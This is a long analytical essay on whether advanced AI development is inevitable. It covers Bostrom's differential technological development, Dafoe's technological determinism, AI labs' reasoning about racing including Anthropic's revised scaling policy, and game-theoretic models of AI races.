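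Bostrom defended long-range forecasting by comparing it to predicting where a traveller will be. Her position after one hour is hard to know, but after five hours she will certainly be at her destination. The comparison only works if the traveller has already decided where to go, and Heilbroner had put the same limit on his claim that inventions come in a fixed order.

### Timing in *Superintelligence*

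In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom combined the conjecture with differential technological development and was more cautious about speed. He distinguished risks that accumulate for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as the risk of nuclear war, from the risk of a single step, such as creating the first superintelligence. Delay adds to the first kind of risk but may reduce the second by giving researchers longer to prepare. If the accumulating risk is 0.1 per cent a year, a 20-year delay adds about two percentage points of risk, and it is worthwhile if the extra safety research reduces the risk of the step by more than that.

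The same reasoning complicates his preference for developing AI before nanotechnology. Suppose AI carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology 10 per cent, and that a successful superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If AI comes first, the total risk is 20 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, it is 10 per cent plus 20 per cent of the remaining 90, or 28 per cent. But if the delay lets researchers cut the risk from AI to below about 11 per cent, developing nanotechnology first is safer.

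In 2002 Bostrom saw a strong case for pursuing information technology "as vigorously as possible". By 2014 he thought faster computer hardware was probably bad for humanity's long-term survival, since it would make superintelligence easier to build before anyone knew how to control it. He doubted that anyone could do much about the pace of hardware progress.

Bostrom also pointed out that people use the futility argument inconsistently. When a government proposes to cut research on a dangerous technology, scientists object that the work will go ahead abroad, but hardly anyone objects to a funding increase on the grounds that foreigners would have done the work anyway. If research moves so easily that a cut is pointless, an increase is mostly pointless too. Bostrom suspected self-interest was the cause. The inconsistency is partly defensible, since a country may want the skills and profits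 at home wherever the discovery happens, but this concerns who gets the technology rather than whether it arrives.

### Yudkowsky on how many people must cooperate

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, sorted strategies by how much cooperation they need. A unanimous strategy fails if one small group defects. A majority strategy needs most of a legislature, most voters or most countries. A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to complete a task.

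He thought unanimous strategies were unworkable, and that a majority strategy could succeed only after a movement had grown from nothing into a force that beats its opponents, which takes decades and some luck. He warned that history books make success look more likely than it is, because they describe the movements that had an impact and leave out the far larger number that did not. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but much easier than changing politics worldwide.

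The classification favours building technologies over restraining them. One group can speed up a technology it likes, which is a local strategy, but slowing a dangerous one usually takes a majority, and giving one up completely tends to require everybody. Yudkowsky therefore advised people to ask how much they could realistically speed up or slow down each technology, and which they would rather see first. This advice is close to Bostrom's proposal, and more measured than Yudkowsky's own 2001 argument that Moore's law would let a lone hacker build AI whatever governments did.

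His argument depends on his stated assumption that the first AI to pass some threshold can either destroy humanity or protect it from every later AI, so one careful project is enough. He also considered the alternative, in which no single AI can do catastrophic damage and a majority of benevolent ones can keep the others in check. Ordinary laws might then work, such as a requirement that researchers report what they are doing to make their systems safe, since it would be enough for most of them to comply.

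But the assumption that makes one careful project sufficient also means that a careless project would be fatal if it finished first. A single defector can therefore defeat the plan to build a benevolent AI first, just as it can defeat a ban. If ten equally capable projects are running and only one is careful, its chance of finishing first is one in ten. So the strategy is local only for a group with a long lead over everybody else. Any other group also needs its rivals to cooperate.

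How many people must agree also depends on the technology's supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a few governments could slow the largest AI projects without persuading most of the world. Building advanced AI has also become far more expensive than Yudkowsky's comparison suggested. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. By then the "local" strategy was open only to organisations with very large investors.

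By 2014 restraint had become one of several options to assess. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014) surveyed proposals that relied on society as well as those that relied on the machine's design, and reported that many researchers expected AGI within 20 to 100 years. With a range that wide, even somebody certain that AGI will arrive has good reason to care about what speeds it up or slows it down.

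### Dafoe's typology

Dafoe began his doctorate at Cornell, in a department known for studying how social choices shape technology. In a February 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he recalled that he had wanted to explain long-run patterns such as Moore's law, but his department told him that this was technological determinism and that nobody serious held that view. Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015) replied that scholars were using the term mainly to dismiss people. He redefined it as a matter of degree, so that a claim is more determinist the more it emphasizes technology's independence and its power to shape society.

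Several different claims belong to this family, and only some of them imply that anything is inevitable:

- Technological politics means that people pursue political goals by designing things. Paris's straight boulevards made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Here somebody chose the effect, so the idea has little to do with inevitability.
- Technological momentum means that past investment makes it costly to change direction. Once Americans had built spread-out cities around the car, a dense centre for pedestrians became hard to create. People made the early choices, but later generations have fewer.
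- Unintended consequences, which Bimber had also listed, leave society drifting, in Winner's view, with neither human plans nor a fixed path to determine where it ends up.
- Large-scale trends, such as the growth in the energy that civilisations use, seem to continue whatever particular people want. This is the claim that matters most for AI.

Dafoe suspected that scholars overstate momentum. He thought costs and benefits would usually have led to the same path even if somebody had invested early in electric cars or wind power, which many people believe would then have won. He made a similar point about neural networks. The main ideas existed long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. Once any doctoral student could afford to experiment, somebody was bound to find out that they worked. This is a good argument that a breakthrough is hard to delay after the price of computing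 has fallen, but it doesn't show that the price had to fall.

### Why scholars at different scales disagree

Dafoe argued that determinists and their critics could both be right at different scales. The historian Thomas Misa observed in 1988 that scholars who study individual workshops and firms tend to find choice everywhere, while those who study whole centuries tend to find necessity. A close study of the bicycle, for example, shows rival designs and inventors who did not know which would win, but over a long enough period almost every society that had one kind of tool later had a more powerful kind.

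He compared the critics to scientists who study waves by watching the wind and throwing stones into the water. If somebody reports that the sea is highest when the Moon is overhead, the others should not dismiss the report just because nobody can yet explain how the Moon moves water. A pattern without a known cause may still be real. But it is reasonable to ask for the cause before relying on the pattern, and many patterns in history turn out to be accidents of how the historian chose cases.

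The distinction matters for AI because people move between scales without noticing. An inevitability claim that is true over several centuries may still leave a government free to choose for several decades, and most proposals to slow AI would delay it by much less than that. Dafoe's own career fits his theory. He left the research centre he had founded for Google DeepMind, partly because he thought that a great deal depends on the ideas and character of the few people involved at pivotal moments.

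### How competition selects a technology

The historian Lynn White's old reply to determinists is that a new device opens a door but does not compel anyone to enter. Dafoe answered that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through", a theory he called military-economic adaptationism.

A group can use or ignore a new technology as long as nobody else gains much from it. Once one group adopts the technology and becomes richer or stronger, its neighbours must adopt it too or gradually lose territory, customers or people to that group. After enough rounds, most of the surviving societies use the technology, including many that disliked it. This can happen without anyone wanting it and without technology having a will of its own.

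Most societies imagine what would happen if they fell behind and adopt the technology in advance rather than waiting to lose a war, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing aircraft. This explains why the pressure to adopt can be strong in peacetime, when a historian studying one government would find no battles.

Dafoe's main example was Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, restricted guns and most contact with foreigners for more than 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon, demanded trade and promised to return with more ships. Within 15 years the old government had fallen, and its successor imported Western industry as fast as it could. Japan defeated Russia in a war half a century after Perry's visit.

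Dafoe oversimplified this story when he said that Japan had lost the technology of firearms. Gunsmiths went on making them under licence, and villagers used them against animals that ate their crops. Japan gave up military competition, and with it the reason to improve its guns. The century before supports his mechanism even better than the story he told. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, when its warlords were fighting one another, and within a few decades large armies depended on them. Japan neglected the weapon once one government ruled the whole country, then rushed to catch up when a stronger rival appeared.

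### When the pressure is strong

The Japanese case suggests that competition forces a choice only when a rival is able and willing to exploit the difference. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has survived among friendlier neighbours and allies. In the interview, Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, but thought fear of losing ground to an adversary could still push a government to act.

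The size of the advantage also matters, because it determines how long a society can hold out. A society that forgoes a war-winning weapon loses the next war, whereas an economic disadvantage builds up over years. If a technology raises its users' annual growth rate by d, an abstainer whose economy starts out the same size falls behind by a factor of e^(dt) after t years. With one extra percentage point of growth, the users' economy becomes twice as large as the abstainer's in about 69 years. With three points it takes 23 years, and with ten points it takes seven.

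Countries have those years to reach an agreement. If they need ten years to negotiate and verify a treaty, they have little to fear from a technology that takes 69 years to double a rival's relative strength, but much to fear from one that takes seven. Even intense rivals can reach agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting missile defences in 1969 and signed a treaty in 1972 that lasted 30 years.

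Where AI falls in this range depends on how suddenly it brings change, which Hanson and Vinge had already disagreed about. If it adds a percentage point or so to growth, as many economists have expected, states have decades to negotiate, but if it brings a sudden breakthrough, they would have to agree beforehand. People who forecast the most dramatic change therefore have the strongest reason to want an early treaty.

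Economic pressure can force change without any threat of war. Dafoe cited the historian Thomas Hughes's account of electricity in Britain. Small local companies supplied it, which suited the country's attachment to local government. In the interview he said this lasted until the Second World War made the cost too high. But Parliament had created the board that built the national grid well before then, in 1926. The First World War had already exposed the waste, so the mechanism still fits, though cost was a major reason for the change and it took years of argument.

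### Objections to the mechanism

Selection is reliable when there are many competitors and many rounds of competition. Even then it can be slow: more than two centuries passed between Tokugawa Japan's restriction of guns and the arrival of Perry's warships in 1853, which exposed the country's military weakness. A contest over advanced AI may involve two governments, a handful of companies and a single round. The result would then depend heavily on what a few leaders believe and choose, whereas the effects of such choices average out over centuries.

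Older history offers mixed evidence on how the pressure works. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues traced military technologies across pre-industrial societies over almost 10,000 years. They found that world population, connections between regions, and key advances such as iron-working and horse-riding best explained the pattern, while the size and sophistication of particular states mattered little. This supports Dafoe's view that no single state controls the overall trend, and his mechanism would need connections between regions. But the study does not explain what happened to states that refused the weapons.

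Fear of competition can also mislead. Dotson (2015), writing in science and technology studies, drew attention to the social processes that lead people to believe certain technologies are unavoidable. Dafoe partly accepted this problem, saying that if leaders act on an imagined threat, an observer could equally say that an ideology of capitalism or military greatness drives them. The two explanations differ on what would happen to a country that abstained, and its leaders are right to feel compelled only if it would really fall behind.

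Selection cannot filter out a technology that destroys users and non-users alike, because nobody survives to learn from the mistake. A society that can foresee a competitive threat might also foresee this danger, which is the best reason to think that imagined competition may not always push societies towards adoption.

The mechanism also stops if the competitors unite. Bostrom reached this conclusion in an appendix to *Existential Risks* (2002) about a distant future in which software minds copy themselves. Minds that spend time on anything unproductive, including most of what people value, would lose to those that do not. A society could tax the ruthless minds and subsidise the others, but it would then lose to societies that did neither. The only escape he saw was a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.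 *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) developed the same fear that unguided evolution could eliminate the forms of life people care about.

Bostrom's remedy is broader than necessary for controlling one technology. The countries that limited missile defences went on competing in almost everything else. An AI treaty would have to last and cover the states able to build AI, but it would not need to end competition for markets or influence. If AI were useful in nearly every field, the treaty would be harder to keep than the missile treaty, because each side would be giving up much more.

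### Whether people can choose the order

Dafoe later helped develop Bostrom's proposal in a paper on "differential technology development", which he circulated in 2022 with Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett and Anders Sandberg, who had answered Lanier on the Extropians list. The published version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024), moved the emphasis from single technologies to interactions between them. A society can delay a technology that raises a risk and advance others that reduce it, either by defending against the harm, by making the dangerous technology safer, or by replacing it. The paper's precedent was low-emission energy, which governments promoted to limit climate change. To do this deliberately, people must be able to foresee a technology's effects and change when it arrives, and Sandbrink et al concluded that both are sometimes possible.

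In 2025 Dafoe was more doubtful. Choosing between two paths requires knowing that both are workable, and investors pay well for that knowledge, so somebody is probably already pursuing the better one. The chooser must then predict the consequences of each path, including the inventions it will lead to. Dafoe still thought safety research was a very good investment, but he noted that companies need well-behaved AI systems to sell them, so the market would have produced some of the same work a little later.

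Dafoe's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which engineers train a model to produce the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Researchers worried about the safety of AGI helped develop it, and it became one of the techniques that turned language models into popular products. Dafoe guessed that without their work it might have arrived two years later. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the possibility that they had made things worse by speeding AI up. Because the method makes AI both safer and more profitable, it is hard to place in a scheme that sorts technologies into dangerous and protective ones.

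Dafoe's favourite illustration of the policy was the seat belt, which somebody could have invented before the car. In 1885, a year before Karl Benz patented his motor car, an American inventor patented a similar device, a safety belt with hooks for fastening a person to a fixed object. The United States did not require belts in new cars until 1968, and most drivers ignored them until states began to make wearing them compulsory in 1984. The technology saved few people for most of a century because nobody had to use it.

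## Laboratories founded on the belief that AI was coming anyway, 2010–2026

The founders of three leading AI companies acted on versions of the inevitability claim, with far more money than the people who first argued for it. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Each company set out to build very capable AI and make it safe, much as Yudkowsky had proposed in 2000. There is written evidence that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected somebody to build such AI whatever they did, while the evidence for DeepMind's founders is mostly a forecast.

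### Shane Legg's date

DeepMind's founders had ties to the circle around the Singularity Institute. Shane Legg, who founded the company with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had won a prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for his doctoral thesis on machine intelligence, according to One Cerebral's *Can we achieve AGI by 2028?* Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Institute's 2010 conference. Peter Thiel, one of the Institute's main donors, invested in DeepMind soon afterwards.

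Legg's expectations about AI were older than these contacts. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how he had arrived at a date around 2028 so early. Legg said he had formed his view in about 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which convinced him that computing power and the world's data would both grow exponentially for a few decades. A learning method that could use more and more of both would become extremely valuable, so he thought researchers would probably find one, and its success would attract more investment in computers and data. He also worked out that in the 2020s engineers would be able to train a model on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected this to lead eventually to AGI.

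Older forecasts compared computers with the brain and added some years for software. Legg also explained why people would write the software, which makes his forecast more convincing. But it is a prediction about how people respond to incentives, and Legg was one of those people. By founding DeepMind, he helped fund the search for software that he had predicted, so the prediction's success is partly his own doing.

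In 2011 Legg described his AGI forecast as a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates. The most likely year was 2025 and the mean was 2028, assuming no disaster such as a nuclear war. If the waiting time is counted from 2011, these figures imply an even chance of AGI by about 2027 and an 80 per cent chance that it arrives between 2021 and 2036. In 2023, after twelve years of rapid progress, he gave an even chance by 2028, only about a year later. He also told Patel that he would not be surprised to be wrong. A 15-year range leaves plenty of room for the actions of companies and governments to make a difference.

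Patel asked Legg whether DeepMind, which Legg had hoped would advance safety, had mainly advanced capabilities. Legg said it had probably sped them up a bit, but that many of the same things "would have happened before too long anyway". Researchers about to publish often find that somebody else has the same idea. Heilbroner had similarly used simultaneous discovery as evidence that inventions come in a fixed order. Simultaneous discovery is good evidence about ideas that many people can test, but weaker evidence about projects that need a large team and a lot of computing. Legg said that DeepMind could take on more ambitious projects than small academic groups.

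### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and the newsletter Internal Tech Emails reprinted it in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

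Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that might recruit many of the field's top 50 or so people. A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the staff would be paid as if they worked for a startup. This plan is hard to reconcile with his first claim, that humanity could not stop AI. If one new organisation could hire much of the world's best talent, then progress in 2015 depended on a few dozen people and a handful of employers, which is a small number of parties for an agreement. Altman could reply that other researchers would have learned to do the same work within a few years. Even so, he gave no reason for that claim in the email, and his plan needed only the much weaker claim that he and Musk could not stop Google.

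Altman wanted rules for AI, but he put the laboratory first. In June 2015 he was planning to publish a letter about regulation. In Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he advised waiting until the laboratory was under way and then releasing the letter with a message beginning "now that we are doing this", because he suspected that more people would then support it. Musk agreed. A laboratory's founder may well get a better hearing than an outsider, but the limits he asks for would also restrict his own company.

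OpenAI's founders expected an independent board to protect the public. In emails that OpenAI later published, Altman told Musk in November 2015 that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The rule did not cover building such technology. The board's power also proved limited. When it dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

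### How the founders' distrust multiplied the laboratories

Between 2015 and 2023, distrust of existing laboratories helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Musk backed OpenAI because he did not trust DeepMind. Tom's Hardware quotes a 2016 email in which he feared that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 after a power struggle. In 2023 he complained that a nonprofit meant as a counterweight to Google had become a "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft" (Fortune, 2023), and later that year he launched a competitor, xAI. Anthropic's founders had also left OpenAI, partly because they disagreed with its leaders about safety.

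The founders believed that somebody else would build advanced AI anyway, and each new laboratory they started made this more likely to be true. When Altman wrote to Musk, Google was the only company with an obvious lead. By 2026, if one company stopped, several capable rivals would remain, some of them founded by people who had wanted to make the technology safer. Commercial interest would have produced competitors without these founders, as it did in China, but probably somewhat later.

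Some direct evidence suggests that a careful newcomer can make its rivals hurry. Anthropic had trained a first version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of selling it. Hao and Warzel (2023) reported in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* that OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT that November partly because its leaders had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Google then treated ChatGPT as an emergency, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Anthropic's restraint delayed the arrival of chatbots by a few months at most, and rumours of its product may have eliminated even that delay. Hao and Warzel's account relies on what people inside OpenAI told them, and OpenAI would have released a chatbot eventually anyway.

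### What would show that a careful laboratory helps

Anthropic describes its existence as a bet. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, quotes the company's reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Whether the bet is good depends on how Anthropic's entry affects everyone else.

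Suppose that four laboratories are competing, and that whichever finishes first has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful fifth laboratory joins, with a risk of 10 per cent. If all five are equally likely to finish first, the overall risk falls to 18 per cent. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry, raising each laboratory's risk by more than two percentage points, the overall risk ends up higher than before the newcomer joined. If the other four instead follow its example and cut their risk by 2.5 points each, the overall risk falls by another two points, as much as it fell through the newcomer's own chance of winning. When a careful laboratory has several rivals, its influence on them can therefore matter more than whether it wins.

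The most useful evidence that a careful laboratory makes a difference would be a rival adopting a costly safeguard it would otherwise have skipped, or the laboratory itself accepting a commercial loss to keep its own rules. Growing revenue and better models are not evidence either way, because a careless laboratory would have them too. A founder should also be able to say what result would persuade the company to stop competing, because otherwise the premise that others will carry on can justify every decision.

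Anthropic's case that it influences its rivals rests mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety commitments it first published in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies now use filters like its own to block help with biological weapons. These are real changes, though Anthropic is judging its own record. Legg told Patel in 2023 that DeepMind was already thinking about similar commitments but found it hard to write anything concrete. Anthropic may therefore have sped up DeepMind's framework more than caused it.

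The laboratories also say that they need the most capable models to do useful safety research. Some problems do appear only in capable systems. Having a well-funded laboratory take safety seriously also made the subject more respectable. Legg recalled that in about 2013 DeepMind's first safety researcher would work on it only part-time because he feared for his career. But researchers can study a frontier model without building a competing one, as the UK AI Security Institute does when it tests other developers' models. Outsiders depend on the developers' goodwill, however, and rarely see how a model was trained, so outside access answers only part of the laboratories' argument.

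Their other reply is that a leading developer has a stronger voice in policy. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from later in 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists state laws in California, New York and Illinois that the company supported. Amodei now wants mandatory outside testing of the largest models and government power to block the release of dangerous ones. This counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company that believed the technology was coming but did not want to use this belief as an excuse would support rules that bind its competitors as well as itself. It is harder to know how much the support achieved. Anthropic itself says that safety has made little headway with the federal government.

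### Amodei on whether anyone can stop

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He thought powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", because the recipe is so simple that AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing. He argued that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep going. He saw no way to enforce an agreement with those countries.

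The claim about the transistor concerns whether powerful AI would ever arrive and has little bearing on how soon. Even if the transistor's invention in 1947 made AI certain, it could still arrive in 2030 or 2130. A simple recipe is also hard to suppress only if the ingredients are easy to get, and Amodei's own proposal depends on the most important ingredient, chips, being scarce. He wants democracies to slow autocracies down for a few years by denying them chips and chip-making equipment, and then to use some of that lead to build AI more carefully. In a footnote, he describes export controls on chips as simple and says they seem mostly to work.

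If governments can hold back an unwilling country by controlling chips, they have a way to enforce a limit on AI, though an imperfect one. They could use the same supply chain to check that the members of an agreement were keeping to it. Amodei reasonably answers that refusing to sell chips to a rival is much easier than persuading a country to limit itself, and that China is working hard to make its own chips. But he undersells what his plan could achieve by calling it a "slight moderation". He thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away, so if democracies gained a three-year lead and spent two of those years on safety, they would at least double the time available.

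Amodei called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. He did not consider whether the belief that nobody can slow AI might also be self-fulfilling, although governments and competitors are likely to take it seriously from the head of a leading laboratory. He accepted that much stronger action might become necessary if there were better evidence of danger, and in September he called for the leading companies to coordinate on a slower pace.

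### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) a month after the January essay. Under the original policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The policy generally required Anthropic to stop whether or not anyone else did, but a footnote in the 2024 version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent ones.

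Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced that rule. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. The company now publishes recommendations for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do.

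Anthropic promises to delay in only two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models. These are models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has, or will very soon have, such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
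| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument for its safety | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |

Anthropic does not promise to delay if its competitors are close behind and at least one of them is careless, the situation it says it is preparing for. Uncertainty also counts against delay, because both of its promises to delay require strong evidence about other companies' secret work. If Anthropic has four close competitors, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of proving to Anthropic that its precautions are good enough, the chance that all four do so is about 41 per cent.

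If every laboratory adopted the same rules, each would have to match the others, but none would have to move first. A situation in which all of them were careful would therefore be stable, but so would one in which none were. Under its original policy, Anthropic had promised to move first. That promise might not have persuaded anyone, but conditional promises cannot make careless laboratories careful unless a government intervenes or one laboratory volunteers to go first.

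In the post announcing the change, Anthropic also said that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to convince anyone else to act. Some safeguards for the most advanced models may also be impossible for a single company. The think tank RAND had concluded that security strong enough to stop the best-resourced state hackers was not currently possible. These are good reasons to doubt that the old policy would have worked as intended. But if a company cannot make a system safe by itself, that is also a reason not to build it yet. To conclude that it should continue, the company must also assume that others will build the system anyway.

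Anthropic's new policy requires the company to defend its decision in writing if it judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small. It must compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of its directors, must both approve. These requirements are better than an unexamined appeal to competition, although the people who decide still work for or oversee the company that wants to continue.

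The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trusted laboratories' safety promises. The influence Anthropic claimed over its rivals can also weaken their promises, since a competitor can now cite its example to justify making weaker ones. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as any company is. The old commitment mattered because it was supposed to bind Anthropic when pausing would be expensive.

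Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, had not yet arisen. This means it gave up its promise to pause before finding out whether a pause would have influenced its rivals or only weakened its own position. A company that expects to break a promise does better to withdraw it openly in advance, and Anthropic published both the change and its reasons. But the decision is not evidence that unilateral restraint fails, because Anthropic never tried it.

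## The race argument between companies and states, 2013–2026

According to the race argument, rivals are already competing to build advanced AI, so slowing down means losing to them. Anthropic relied on this argument when it dropped its promise to pause, and American officials apply it to China. Like Dafoe's account of military and economic competition, it does not assume exponential progress. But its conclusion depends on how dangerous the competitors think the race is, which people who make the argument often omit.

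### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the work down, so a team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

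If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, a team that lowers its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But with n teams, it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has raised the risk of disaster by ε, an expected loss of ε/n. The teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

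When two teams are fully hostile to each other (e = 1) and µ = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. The chance rises to 80 per cent with five teams and 90 per cent with ten. Every extra team lowers the others' chances of winning, so each has less to lose by taking risks. Two teams that are half as hostile (e = 0.5) both choose complete safety.

The results on information are less intuitive. This table gives the chance of disaster in a race between bitter enemies when the range of skill is twice as wide (µ = 2).

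| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak takes risks to compensate. If every team's skill is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. Extra teams make the race safer in one case, when teams know only their own skill and skill counts for much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2 per cent to about half a per cent. The danger was already small in that case, so the result offers little reassurance about a close race.

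AI companies publish test scores for each new model, so they are closer to the bottom row of the table than the top. The result also complicates arms control, since inspectors who check a treaty may reveal how close the rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues noted, however, that secrecy makes trust and agreement harder.

All the teams in this model have the same motives, so it can't show whether a more careful newcomer would help. The model also doesn't let them agree to stop.

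### When holding back makes sense

Two states, A and B, can each race or hold back. In each cell of this table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gets more by racing whatever B does: 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. If these payoffs are right, the race argument is right too, and a state that holds back alone loses.

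Now suppose that if one or both states race, there is a probability p that both lose everything and get 0. Racing against a state that holds back then has an expected payoff of 4(1 − p). At p = 0.1 this is 3.6, which is still more than the 3 each state gets from mutual restraint. When p is above 0.25, it is less than 3, so neither state gains by abandoning mutual restraint.

However, it is also stable for both to race. If B races, A gets 2(1 − p) by racing and only 1 − p by holding back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, holding back is better for A when q is greater than (1 − p)/(3p). A has to be about 78 per cent sure that B will hold back when p = 0.3, but only just over 33 per cent sure when p = 0.5, so stronger evidence of danger can make restraint the better choice even when A trusts B less.

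Restraint is stable only if both states believe the danger is high enough. If A puts p at 0.4 and B puts it at 0.1, B will race, and A's best reply is to race too. The 25 per cent threshold also depends on scoring a disaster as 0, only one point worse than losing the race. If a disaster scores −10, restraint becomes stable once p exceeds about 7 per cent.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) developed a fuller model of a race between two unequal states. They assumed that racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and asked how bad the catastrophe must be before pausing serves a state's own interest. Both states pause if both fear catastrophe enough, and they race if neither does, especially when they are almost level. Between these extremes, restraint can depend on whether the states trust each other,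 or the leader may pause while the other state races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

American opponents of a pause in AI development describe a race between a cautious leader and a reckless follower. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which said that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, had announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion to reach superintelligence.

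In this model, states are more inclined to race when they are sure what it takes to build superintelligence. When they are moderately uncertain, neither can be confident of winning, and pausing makes sense in more situations. A forecaster who convinces two governments that superintelligence will arrive on schedule may remove one of their reasons to hold back, unless the forecast also frightens them. Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see the danger, but admit that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. The American polls they cite don't measure what China's leaders believe, and a stable pause requires both governments to be afraid.

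### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the fullest cases for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. Like Kurzweil, he began with a trend. He estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms contributed a similar gain, for a combined factor of about ten a year. He thought it strikingly plausible that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and said that this conclusion required only a belief in "straight lines on a graph".

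In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner treated competition with China as a reason to hurry. He expected automated researchers to bring superintelligence soon after they arrived, and superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. He thought China could still catch up, partly by stealing American secrets. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety, but a country with a rival just behind it could not.

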